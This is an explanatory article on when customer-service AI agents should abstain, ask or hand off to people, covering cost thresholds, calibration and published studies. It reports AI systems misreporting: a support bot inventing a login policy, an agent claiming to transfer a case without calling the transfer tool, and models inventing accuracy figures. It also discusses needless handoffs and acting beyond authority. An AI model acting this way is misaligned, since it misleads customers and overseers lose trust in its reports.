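# Training customer-service AI agents to say "I do not know" and hand off, and testing whether they do

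## What counts as abstaining, asking and handing off

A customer-service AI agent, or service agent, is software that talks with a company's customers in ordinary language and carries out tasks for them, such as tracking a parcel or starting a refund. It is built on a large language model, a program that learned from a very large body of text how to continue the text it receives. No company can write down the answer to every question in advance, and a language model will usually produce a fluent reply even when it has nothing to base it on. Companies therefore want the agent to stop and pass the case to a person when it lacks the knowledge, information or authority to continue.

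Researchers and companies use "abstain", "refuse" and "escalate" with overlapping meanings, and a reply can read like a transfer even when no person has received the case. Any measurement of these behaviours depends on how they are defined.

### The parts of a service agent

The language model writes the replies. The company places instructions ahead of every conversation, with rules such as "never promise a delivery date". A search step, called retrieval, takes the customer's message, picks passages from the company's help articles that seem to match, and adds them to the text the model reads. Tools are functions in the company's systems, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. To use one, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software executes it and returns the result. The transfer tool puts the case in a human worker's queue, ideally with the conversation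 so far.

Writing "I am transferring you" and calling the transfer tool are therefore separate outputs, and the model can produce either one without the other.

Designs differ in what triggers a transfer. *ShopEase* (2026) is a design for a shop's support system that first screens the message, works out what the customer wants, gathers the customer's details and retrieves the relevant policies. A separate escalation component then moves the case to human review if the automated steps cannot handle it reliably. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service pipeline that uses signals from the conversation only to propose a transfer. Fixed code, which tracks earlier clarifications and requests for a person, makes the decision.

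In the same work, the search step's top choice was the right help entry in about 57% of cases. The figure rose to about 81% when a language model read the retrieved candidates together with rule-based evidence and chose among them. Roughly one choice in five was still wrong, so having a retrieved article does not by itself give the model grounds for an answer.

### One question about a blender

An invented case shows how the possible replies differ. A customer bought a blender 40 days ago on an online shop's website from a marketplace seller, an outside business that lists its goods there. The customer asks the shop's agent whether the blender can still be returned. The help pages allow 30 days for returns, but they cover only goods that the shop sells itself. The agent can look up orders, start returns and transfer cases.

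Even if it is correct, the agent has no grounds for the easy reply, "No, returns close after 30 days," because the seller may have set a different period.

An agent *abstains* when it declines to answer or act because it lacks adequate grounds. Here the agent would tell the customer that the help pages do not cover marketplace sellers and that it does not know whether this seller accepts returns after 40 days.

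*Clarification* means asking the customer for missing information before going on. If a customer writes only "my blender" and the account shows two, one from the shop and one from the seller, the agent can ask which one the customer means. In the original case, asking the customer would not help, because the customer does not know the seller's terms either.

*Refusal* means declining because a rule forbids the request, whatever the agent knows. If the customer asks for the seller's home address and the company's instructions prohibit disclosing it, the agent should decline even if it has the address on file. An agent that abstains because it lacks the seller's return terms could answer once it had them, but extra information of that kind would not change a refusal.

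*Handoff* means passing the case to a human worker who takes it over; many sources call this escalation. The agent calls the transfer tool, and a worker receives the order, the question and a note that the help pages do not cover it. Abstention and handoff often occur together, but an agent can also say "I do not know" without transferring the case, which is honest but does not help the customer any further. A handoff is needless if the agent could and should have completed the case itself. The 30-day reply is the opposite error, a missed handoff, because the agent answers when it should have passed the case on.

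Published work defines these categories differently. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and includes refusals over potential harm. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test for agents that use tools, counts an agent as abstaining when it asks for a missing detail. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) use the term "informed abstention" for a pause that blocks the agent's next tool call, identifies what is missing and leads to a definite next step. Those steps include clarification, handoff and bounded verification, a single limited check after which the agent either continues or hands off. For the blender, the check could be one lookup of the seller's own terms, if a tool for it exists. Their tests cover personnel records and server administration, not customer service.

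*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work that people and agents share, treats abstention and escalation as separate events. The agent declares an abstention, and a coordinating component records it and then opens an escalation. This separation is more useful for a company, which can learn very little from comparing two sources' abstention rates if one includes questions and rule-based refusals and the other leaves them out.

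### Replies that are hard to classify

Suppose the agent replies, "I am not sure, but marketplace returns usually close after 30 days." *Know Your Limits* calls this mixture of declining and answering partial abstention. For a shop, it is better to count the reply as an answer, because the customer takes it as a no and keeps the blender despite the hedge. A hedge can carry information, and a customer who asks whether the jug survives a dishwasher may be glad of a "probably". But a return period is a commitment that either binds the seller or does not, and someone at the shop or the seller can find out which. The case against hedging is stronger for actions, and *AgentAbstain* gives no credit to an agent that completes a consequential action and adds a warning afterwards.

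If the agent says it does not know and gives the shop's phone number, it has abstained but not handed off, because no worker has the case and the customer has to start again. This may be the best reply available when no staff are on duty, but a company that counts it as a handoff will overstate how many customers reached a person.

Silence after a failed tool call is harder to classify. The agent looks up the seller's terms, the system returns an error, and the conversation stops. Nothing shows that the agent decided to stop, and the customer has learned nothing, but the episode would still do well on a crude count of wrong answers because the agent gave none. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that a deliberate pause and a crash look the same from outside, and ask for a record of the unmet condition, the recovery step and its outcome. If the agent had told the customer that the lookup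 failed and then transferred the case, it would have both abstained and handed off.

The most misleading reply is "I will pass this on to my colleagues" when the agent has opened no ticket and called no transfer tool. It is worse than giving only a phone number, because the customer waits for a call that nobody has arranged. The problem is visible only in the log of tool calls. One checking program that Mazza and Levi (2026) print in *SCOPE* rejects a bare phone number as an escalation but accepts a statement that a human will make contact. It checks only the agent's last reply, so it would accept the empty promise.

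### Six reasons for stopping

The agent can't answer the blender question because the help pages don't cover it. Small changes to the case would give the agent other reasons to stop, and those call for different responses.

| Reason | Version of the blender case | Who can resolve it | Is the answer itself uncertain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The help pages do not cover marketplace sellers | The seller, or a worker who can find out the terms | Yes |
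| Missing customer information | The account shows two blenders and the customer has not said which | The customer | Yes, until the customer replies |
| Conflicting sources | One help page gives marketplace buyers 30 days, another gives them 60 | A worker responsible for the policy | Yes |
| No suitable tool | The seller accepts the return, but the agent's return tool handles only the shop's own goods | A worker with access to the other system | No |
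| No authority | The return period has ended and only a manager may grant an exception | The manager | No |
| Customer asks for a person | The customer does not want to deal with software | Any available worker | Not necessarily |

Only the first three rows concern uncertainty about an answer. In the others, the agent can have every fact right and still need to stop. A company that relies on the agent's confidence, meaning an estimate of the probability that its answer is correct, will miss these cases however good the estimate is. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian take a similar position on agent design. In their design, whether the agent pauses depends on what the specific operation requires, such as a filled-in field or an approval, and not on the model's general confidence. Their example is a request to "give Sarah a bonus". A model could guess which Sarah is meant, but the payroll tool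 needs an identifier, an amount and a justification, and the user has supplied none of them.

Their treatment of authority needs an addition before it fits a shop. In their scheme, an authority gap arises when an action would create a binding commitment or a high-impact change and the user has not approved that exact step. The agent then states what it is about to do and asks for approval. A customer can consent to a return fee that comes out of their own refund, so clarification is enough there. But a customer cannot grant an exception to the shop's return period, so that request needs a handoff. An agent that instead asks the customer to confirm the exception will get a yes and act without authority.

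An agent can also consult a human while keeping the case, which falls between asking the customer and handing off. *CHAP* describes a support agent whose customer has two active orders and mentions cancelling only one. The agent asks a human a short question with fixed options, records the reply and finishes the task itself. The proposal also includes a default that applies if the human does not answer in time, but if that default is to cancel one of the orders, the agent is still guessing.

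Recording why an agent abstained can help a company find the underlying problem. *CHAP* attaches a category to each abstention, such as insufficient evidence, policy conflict or authority boundary, and treats a high abstention rate as a possible sign of missing tools, incomplete help pages, unclear policies or badly set limits on what the agent may do. A shop that sees forty abstentions a week about marketplace returns should write a help article if one is missing, but an article will not help if the cases concern exceptions that only a manager may grant.

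Handoff counts from live operations combine handoffs made for different reasons. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, separates transfers triggered when a monitoring algorithm detected customer frustration or scepticism from those in which human workers stepped in first. Neither kind requires the AI agent to be unsure, so a rising handoff rate may reflect angrier customers rather than a more cautious agent.

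### What guessing has cost

Handoffs take up workers' time and make customers wait, so whether one is worth it depends partly on how much harm a wrong answer could do. Two public cases give an idea of that harm.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. A chatbot on the site replied that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its reply linked to a page saying that the airline did not accept such claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at the ordinary fare and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. Air Canada did not pay, though in February 2023 one of its representatives conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words". These facts come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024),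 a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Air Canada argued to the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for all the information on its website. The link to the correct page did not excuse the airline, because the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its site against another. This is directly relevant to hedged guesses, since pointing the customer to better information did not undo a wrong answer. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the company had not taken reasonable care to make its statement accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 including interest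 and fees.

The decision is weaker evidence about language models than its fame suggests, because Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the chatbot may have followed a fixed script. Speaking to a person also did not fix the problem. On 11 November Moffatt phoned a representative, who said the fare would be about $380 for each flight, but there is no evidence that the representative mentioned the rule on later claims. A representative who has not seen the chatbot's answer has no reason to correct it, which is one argument for including the conversation in a handoff.

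In the second case, the company confirmed that an AI system had written the reply. In April 2025, users of Cursor, a coding assistant from the startup Anysphere, found that switching between devices logged them out. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that those who wrote to customer support received an email from "Sam", a bot, which called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy, though no such policy existed. eWeek quotes the email, from a Reddit post since deleted, as describing "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

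Anysphere's cofounder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit and wrote, "We have no such policy." Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which excerpts a report by the technology site The Register, includes his later explanation. The logouts seem to have come from a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which processes finish. On slow connections, it created unwanted sessions. The company refunded the developer who raised the issue and began labelling AI-written support emails.

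This was a more serious case of missing knowledge than the blender. No help article could have supplied the right answer, because the cause was a bug that the company had yet to investigate. A handoff would have sent the complaint to someone who could look into it. Instead, the agent told customers about an invented policy, which implied that there was nothing to fix. Goldman reports that users cancelled their subscriptions, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* describes the cancellations with similar caution, but neither gives a number.

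## When a handoff is worth its cost

A company could avoid nearly all of its agent's wrong answers by passing every case to a person, but it would need as many support workers as it did before it had the agent. A handoff is worth its cost when the expected cost of a wrong answer is higher than the cost of the worker's time. A company that can estimate the cost of a wrong answer and of a worker's time can calculate how confident its agent should be before it answers.

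### The cost rule

Suppose the agent has an answer ready and must either send it or hand off the case. Let p be the probability that the answer is correct. A correct answer costs the company nothing, while a wrong one leads to refunds, repeat contacts and lost customers. The answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of sending it is:

(1 − p) × cost of an error

A handoff costs a fixed amount of labour, whether or not the agent's answer would have been right. It is the cheaper choice when:

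labour cost < (1 − p) × cost of an error

Dividing both sides by the cost of an error and solving for p gives the rule:

hand off when p < 1 − (labour cost / cost of an error)

The right-hand side is the threshold, the confidence below which the agent should hand off. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so a $1 handoff and a $10 error give the same threshold as a $6 handoff and a $60 error.

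Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, credit the rule to Chow (1970), who studied pattern-recognition systems that could "reject" an input instead of classifying it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply the rule to language-model agents and prove that, if the agent's confidence is accurate, no other threshold gives a lower expected cost.

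The agent needs a precise estimate of p only when p is near the threshold. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, with a threshold of 0.80 it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, because the system answers either way.

### The blender with prices

Suppose a handoff costs $6 of a worker's time and a wrong answer about a return costs $60. The confidence threshold for answering is then 1 − 6/60 = 0.90. If 85% of marketplace sellers close returns after 30 days, the reply "No, returns close after 30 days" to the customer with the 40-day-old blender is right with probability 0.85. Sending it has an expected cost of 0.15 × $60 = $9, more than the $6 handoff, so the agent should hand off even though the reply is probably correct.

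The threshold depends on how much a wrong answer would cost. If the customer asks whether the jug survives a dishwasher and a wrong answer costs $15, the threshold falls to 0.60. For a $600 error, it rises to 0.99. Chow's rule allows for this, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) formulates the rule with a rejection cost that can vary from case to case. A single threshold for all of a shop's questions is simpler to run, but it will be too strict for some and too lax for others.

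The calculation assumes that the agent's confidence is accurate. The table compares such an agent with one that overestimates its probability of being right by 0.10 and one that underestimates it by 0.10. All three use a threshold of 0.90.

| True p | Expected cost of answering | Cost of a handoff | Accurate agent | Overrates by 0.10 | Underrates by 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $3 | $6 | Answers | Answers | Hands off |
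| 0.85 | $9 | $6 | Hands off | Answers | Hands off |
| 0.75 | $15 | $6 | Hands off | Hands off | Hands off |

When its true probability of being correct is 0.85, the overrating agent estimates 0.95 and sends the answer, at an expected cost of $9 instead of $6. Its effective threshold is 0.80 rather than 0.90. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove more generally that a constant bias shifts the effective threshold by the same amount, and that the expected cost grows with the size of the bias in either direction. An agent that underrates itself by 0.10 hands off every question it is not certain to answer correctly. If most of a shop's questions are routine, with p above 0.90, this excess caution can cost more in total than overconfidence.

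A company could correct the bias by moving the threshold if the bias were the same everywhere, but a service agent may overestimate its accuracy on returns and underestimate it on deliveries, so no single threshold suits both. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. In that situation, Hendrickx and colleagues recommend deriving the threshold from the system's measured performance. For a shop, this would mean taking past cases with known correct answers, calculating the total cost at each possible threshold and choosing the threshold with the lowest total.

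The past cases must include ones the agent answered. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it. If such a system overestimates its accuracy on one kind of question, it stops sending those questions for review and never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate. The paper's method starts from a pessimistic estimate, so it hands off more at first and answers more as reviews accumulate. A shop could get similar evidence by having workers check a random sample of the agent's answers.

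### When the worker can also be wrong

The rule so far assumes that the worker who takes over is always right. If workers err 5% of the time, a handoff costs $6 in labour plus 0.05 × $60 = $3 in expected errors, or $9 in total. Answering also costs $9 at p = 0.85, so the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.85. In general, the threshold is the reliability of whoever takes over minus the ratio of handoff cost to error cost, here 0.95 − $6/$60 = 0.85. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives this formula for a small model that can pass its work to a larger one.

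Shaikh's basic model assumes that the stronger party is equally reliable however confident the weaker one is. That is doubtful in customer service, because a question with no help article is often hard for workers too. A company that assumes its workers are always right will therefore set its threshold too high. If workers get 30% of the marketplace questions wrong, the threshold for those questions is only 0.60, so the agent should send its 30-day reply. Giving workers access to the sellers' terms would be a better remedy, though.

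### Permission and requests for a person

Suppose the return period for one of the shop's own blenders has ended and only a manager may grant an exception. Managers grant one in 99% of cases like this. The expected cost of granting it without asking is $0.60, against $6 for a handoff, so under the cost rule the agent should act. It should hand off anyway, because p measures only whether the agent has predicted the manager's decision correctly, and a good prediction does not give it the manager's authority.

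It is better for the agent to check permission first and apply the cost rule only to actions it may take. If the company instead added a penalty for every unauthorised promise to the calculation, the agent could overstep its limits whenever the penalty was lower than the cost of a handoff. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) builds this separation between permission and cost into its decision model, where any new evidence can change the agent's beliefs but only a verified permission event can change its record of permissions.

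A customer who asks for a person poses a similar problem. The agent may be 99% sure of the answer, and $0.60 is again less than $6. A company could include the risk that the customer leaves in frustration, which would make a handoff more attractive. In some countries, though, the law requires a handoff. Spain's Law 10/2025 (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025) requires companies to provide a person when a customer demands one. It covers basic services such as energy and transport, as well as other companies selling to consumers in Spain that had at least 250 workers, turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million in the previous year. *Customer service under consumer protection law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Clifford Chance, gives the standard for phone calls as a person within three minutes on average, in at least 95% of cases. A company covered by the law should hand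 off these requests automatically, however confident the agent is.

### A long queue

A fixed labour cost is realistic only when an expert is free. When customers are waiting, one more handoff also adds to the waiting time. Saketos and colleagues replace the fixed cost with a marginal cost, which is the price of the expert's work plus the expected increase in future costs from a longer queue. The rule has the same form, but its threshold now depends on the backlog.

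Suppose each minute of a customer's wait costs the shop $0.25 and its only worker averages four minutes per case. A customer who joins behind eleven others spends about 48 minutes in the queue and with the worker, which adds $12 to the $6 of labour. The threshold falls to 1 − 18/60 = 0.70, so the agent would hand off the 30-day reply on a quiet morning but send it during a rush. The full cost is higher still, because customers who arrive later will also wait longer.

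Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, prove in a mathematical model that a system should accept more risk before it escalates as the backlog grows, but escalate more readily when the AI has become less reliable. These two rules can conflict, for example when a shop changes its return policy overnight and its help pages are out of date, so the agent makes more errors just as the queue fills up. Wang and Rachev find that beyond a certain limit, no escalation threshold can maintain safety standards without the queue growing endlessly.

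The number of workers needed to handle handoffs is easy to calculate. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) models a chatbot that passes every case it fails to resolve to a human queue. If one customer arrives per minute, the chatbot resolves 80% of cases and each remaining case takes four minutes, the queue needs 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 of a worker. If the chatbot resolves only 70%, the queue needs 1.2 workers, and one worker will fall further and further behind. Changing the handoff threshold can't add the missing capacity, so the company has to hire someone, improve the chatbot or accept more wrong answers.

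The evidence for queue-dependent thresholds comes from models and simulations, not from live customer service. Saketos and colleagues tested their method on mathematics and medical questions with a simulated expert queue. Accounting for the queue did not help when experts finished each case before the next arrived, but it was essential when they were slower. *Optimal Targeting in Dynamic Systems* (2025) simulated a support service in which human help could be worse than an immediate AI answer for some customers once more than seven people were waiting. Even when the queue was short, the best policy handed off only some customers, to keep places free for those who would gain more.

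Lowering the threshold during a rush also means giving customers worse answers at busy times. The formula produces this result partly because it includes only two options. An agent can also say it does not know and arrange for a worker to reply by email the next day. This takes the same labour, but the customer does not have to wait in a live queue. For a blender return, a day's delay is usually harmless, so the shop should offer the delayed reply before it lets the agent guess.

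A company also should not save time by passing on a case without its history. Customers surveyed by Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, preferred a transfer in which the first worker explained the case to the next, even when this meant a longer wait.

### A cheap question can beat both options

Now suppose the customer has two blenders on the account, one from the shop and one from the marketplace seller. Both are 40 days old, and the customer is equally likely to be asking about either. The reply "No, returns close after 30 days" has a 0.99 probability of being right for the shop's blender and 0.85 for the seller's, an average of 0.92. This is above the 0.90 threshold, so under the cost rule the agent answers, at an expected cost of $4.80.

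Asking which blender the customer means is cheaper still. The agent then answers at an expected cost of $0.60 if it is the shop's, or hands off for $6 if it is the seller's. The average is $3.30, so asking saves $1.50 before counting the customer's effort to reply. If we value that effort at $0.50, asking still saves $1.00, so the agent should ask.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into a procedure for language models. The model estimates how likely each possible user intention is, then works out the best action after each possible answer to a question. It asks only if the expected improvement exceeds the cost of asking. In tests that included flight choice and a web shop with incomplete requests, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. However, because the estimates come from the language model itself,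 an overconfident model will ask too rarely.

The burden of asking a question is hard to measure. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) bases it on message length, with no penalty for an agent's message under 100 words or a user's reply under 50, and a rising penalty above those limits. A shop could instead use the share of customers who abandon the chat after a question, which is closer to what it stands to lose.

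*Proactive Service Agents* notes that an answer has no information value if it does not change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its possible actions. Asking the customer for the marketplace seller's return terms, for example, is not worthwhile, however little effort it takes, because the answer would change none of these.

### Whose losses count

The $60 in the blender case is the full loss from a wrong answer, but the shop may bear only part of it. Suppose the whole loss falls on the customer, and the shop compensates one customer in ten because the others never discover the error or do not complain. A wrong answer then costs the shop $6 on average, the same as a handoff. The threshold falls to zero, and an agent that minimises the shop's costs would never hand off. If the shop compensated one customer in five, the threshold would be 0.50.

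Published cost models often measure errors by what they cost the operator. Wang and Rachev count the expected liability, regulatory penalties and damage to reputation from an error, so a customer's uncompensated loss counts only if it leads to one of these. Labour costs are much easier to measure than error costs. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which applies the same trade-off to content moderation, multiplies reviewers' time by their hourly rate. A company can easily combine a precise figure for labour with a low guess for errors, which makes handoffs look expensive. A target for cases closed without a person further discourages handoffs.

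Air Canada bore the cost of one wrong answer only because Moffatt took the airline to a tribunal. A company that wants its threshold to protect customers should count all their losses, including those it will never have to repay, as well as their waiting time. If a handoff costs the customer $5 in waiting, its total cost is $11 and the threshold falls from 0.90 to about 0.82, which is still far above zero.

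### How language models make the trade-off

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether language models behave as the cost rule requires. Their tasks came from records of human decisions outside customer service. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. A fifth task, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, was a side check.

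In each trial, the model first made a prediction, usually aided by an accuracy figure from a simple statistical model (for example, that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700). It then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a human. By varying the accuracy figure, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju could fit a line for each model and find its implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half of its cases. The last column of the table shows the ratio of error cost to handoff cost for which that threshold would be correct.

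| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A value over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even with perfect accuracy. A model with a low threshold acts on some cases that a model with a high threshold would escalate. Neither threshold is a mistake in itself, since the prompts in this part of the study stated no costs. But a shop where a handoff costs $6 and an error costs $60 needs a threshold of 90%. It would get far too many guesses from GPT-5-mini and roughly the right behaviour from GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same developer. Size and model family did not predict the threshold,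 so a company has to measure it for the model it uses. The values are rough because some models did not escalate steadily less as accuracy rose.

To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers removed the accuracy figure and matched the model's new escalation rate to the stated accuracy that had produced the same rate before. By this indirect measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but they were as much as 38 percentage points too low on loans and as much as 27 too high on toxic comments. With errors like these, using one threshold for all tasks would cause needless handoffs on some and missed handoffs on others.

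The study then tried to correct the behaviour by adding a sentence to the prompt: "Implementing a wrong answer costs 4× more than escalating." At that ratio, the model should escalate when its answer is less than 75% likely to be right. Qwen3.5-9B chose the action with the lower expected loss in 62.0% of cases with the original prompt, 63.9% with the added sentence and 61.9% with extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning first. With both, it reached 78.8%. GPT-5-mini rose from 64.7% to 75.8% with the sentence alone, 73.2% with more reasoning alone and 87.1% with both. The paper's introduction says that such prompts have no effect on their own, but this holds only for Qwen3.5-9B. The runs with extra reasoning used 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250, so their figures are less certain.

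Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on example replies that worked through the cost rule. In each example, the model subtracts the accuracy given in the prompt from 100% to get the error rate, multiplies this by the cost ratio and compares the result with 1. At 91% accuracy and a ratio of 4, the result is 0.09 × 4 = 0.36, so the model should act. At a ratio of 20, the result is 1.8, so the model should escalate.

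The training examples covered hotel bookings, loans and toxic comments, with cost ratios from 2 to 50. In almost every test, the trained model chose the cheaper action 100% of the time. The exception was hotel cases where the prompt stated the costs in dollars, at 98.3%. The model also scored 100% on the film task, which it had not seen in training, so it had learned a procedure that carries over to new subjects.

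But the procedure relies on an accuracy figure that the prompt supplies. When the researchers removed the figure, the score fell to about 84% on hotel bookings and loans. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an overly optimistic accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. Even the 84% score overstates the model's ability, because at extreme cost ratios almost any guess leads to the right choice. At a ratio of 50, the threshold is 98%, so a made-up accuracy of 80% leads the model to escalate, which is nearly always correct. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75% and the exact figure matters, the score was only 48–68%.

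A service agent is usually in this second situation, because no one tells it how likely its reply about a blender is to be right. If it invented figures in the same range, it would hand off nearly every case at a shop with a 90% threshold, including the easy ones. The shop could give it a figure from its own records, such as that 97% of the agent's past answers about the shop's return period were correct. But that figure is an average over a whole category of questions, and it would be misleading for the one customer whose blender came from someone else.

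## How an agent can tell that it does not know

A service agent has to estimate for itself how likely its reply is to be right. It can use the probabilities the model assigns to its words, ask the model a second question, compare several replies, read the model's internal activity, or check how well a help article matched the question. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on trivia, mathematics and reading comprehension. None of the experiments below used customer-service conversations, so the methods' error rates in that setting are unknown.

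### What makes a confidence score useful

Suppose a shop has 1,000 past cases in which the agent drafted an answer with a confidence score, and workers have checked every answer.

| Confidence | Cases | Correct | Accuracy | Coverage if the agent answers at this level and above | Accuracy of the answers it sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 372 | 93% | 40% | 93% |
| 0.85 | 300 | 225 | 75% | 70% | 85% |
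| 0.75 | 200 | 130 | 65% | 90% | 81% |
| 0.55 | 100 | 43 | 43% | 100% | 77% |

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Answers given with 0.85 confidence should be right 85% of the time, but here they are right only 75%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy in the four rows are 2, 10, 10 and 12 percentage points. Their average, weighted by the number of cases, is called the expected calibration error, and here it is 7 points.

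Coverage is the share of cases the agent answers itself. With a score threshold of 0.90, which suits a handoff that costs $6 and an error that costs $60, the agent answers 400 of 1,000 cases, a coverage of 40%, and gets 28 of them wrong. It hands off the other 600, including 398 for which it had drafted correct answers, because the score does not separate those drafts well enough from the 202 wrong ones.

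Good calibration does not guarantee good separation. An agent that gave every answer a confidence of 0.77 would be perfectly calibrated on these cases, but the shop could only send all of its answers or none. The usual measure of separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The scores in the table have an AUROC of 0.74. A company can improve calibration by relabelling scores, for example by treating 0.85 as 0.75, but this cannot improve separation because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

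An average can also hide lower accuracy on one type of question. Suppose 40 of the 400 cases in the top row concern marketplace returns, and the agent got 34 of them right. That is 85%, against 94% for the other 360. The row as a whole still clears the 0.90 threshold, so the agent sends its 30-day reply to the customer with the marketplace blender when it should hand off the question.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

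A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the whole answer is one token, such as an option number in a multiple-choice question, that token's probability directly measures the model's confidence.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence this way in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, using 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The raw probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers applied temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. For example, GPT-4o's constant of 4.1 changes the probabilities of two options with raw scores of 4 and 0 from 98% and 2% to 73% and 27%. DeepSeek was so overconfident that it needed a constant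 of 29.3. After scaling, GPT-4o's expected calibration error was 4.6 percentage points and its AUROC was 0.90.

Free text is harder to score because the same answer can be worded in many ways, each with its own probability. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". A low probability may therefore only mean that the reply can be phrased in many ways. A shop could avoid this by having the model first choose between "can be returned", "cannot be returned" and "cannot tell", and then write the reply.

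However, the third option may not work as intended. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration became much worse. Even their largest model chose that option too rarely, and 20 worked examples in the prompt did not help.

A company can also ask the model to state its confidence in words, which works even when the model's provider does not reveal token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model a question with its own earlier answer and asked it to pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the corrected token probabilities did. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, so a model can be confident by one and doubtful by the other. Because a stated figure is generated text, the model can also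 make it up, as Qwen3.5-9B did in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments.

### Asking the model to check itself

Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced two further measures. The first, P(True), is the probability a model gives to "true" when it is shown its own answer to a question and asked to choose between "true" and "false". With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding worked examples improved the calibration. On short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped.

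Models of every size could judge smaller models' answers more easily than larger models' answers, and they tended to rate their own answers as plausible. A model that overlooked the seller when answering the blender question may well do so again when checking its answer.

The model predicts P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", from the question alone, without a proposed answer. To train it, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct ones as the target, so a question with 20 correct answers had a target of two-thirds. They then added an extra output to the model to predict this share.

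On new trivia questions, P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.86. It carried over unevenly to other tasks, reaching 0.93 on simple arithmetic but only 0.61 on completing stories and 0.62 on mathematical word problems. Adding stories, arithmetic and programming to the training raised the figure for stories to 0.85. The P(IK) scores themselves were also mostly too low on unfamiliar tasks. A shop that trained such a predictor on delivery questions therefore could not rely on it for returns without testing it there, and might get needless handoffs.

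Most of these results come from models trained only to continue text. Service agents use models trained further to follow instructions and produce replies that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested one such model and found its probabilities badly calibrated, although dividing its raw scores by 2.5 largely fixed the problem. Kumaran and colleagues later tested four models, all of which needed a divisor above 4. A company therefore cannot assume from the encouraging 2022 results that a model's raw probabilities are calibrated.

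### Comparing repeated answers

Another way to estimate confidence is to generate several replies to the same question, with some randomness, and see whether they agree. Since two replies can mean the same thing in different words, a measure called semantic entropy first groups them by meaning. It then calculates:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of replies in group i. If five of ten replies are "no", three are "yes" and two are "ask the seller", H is about 1.49. If all ten fall in one group, H is zero. The agent would abstain when H is above a chosen limit.

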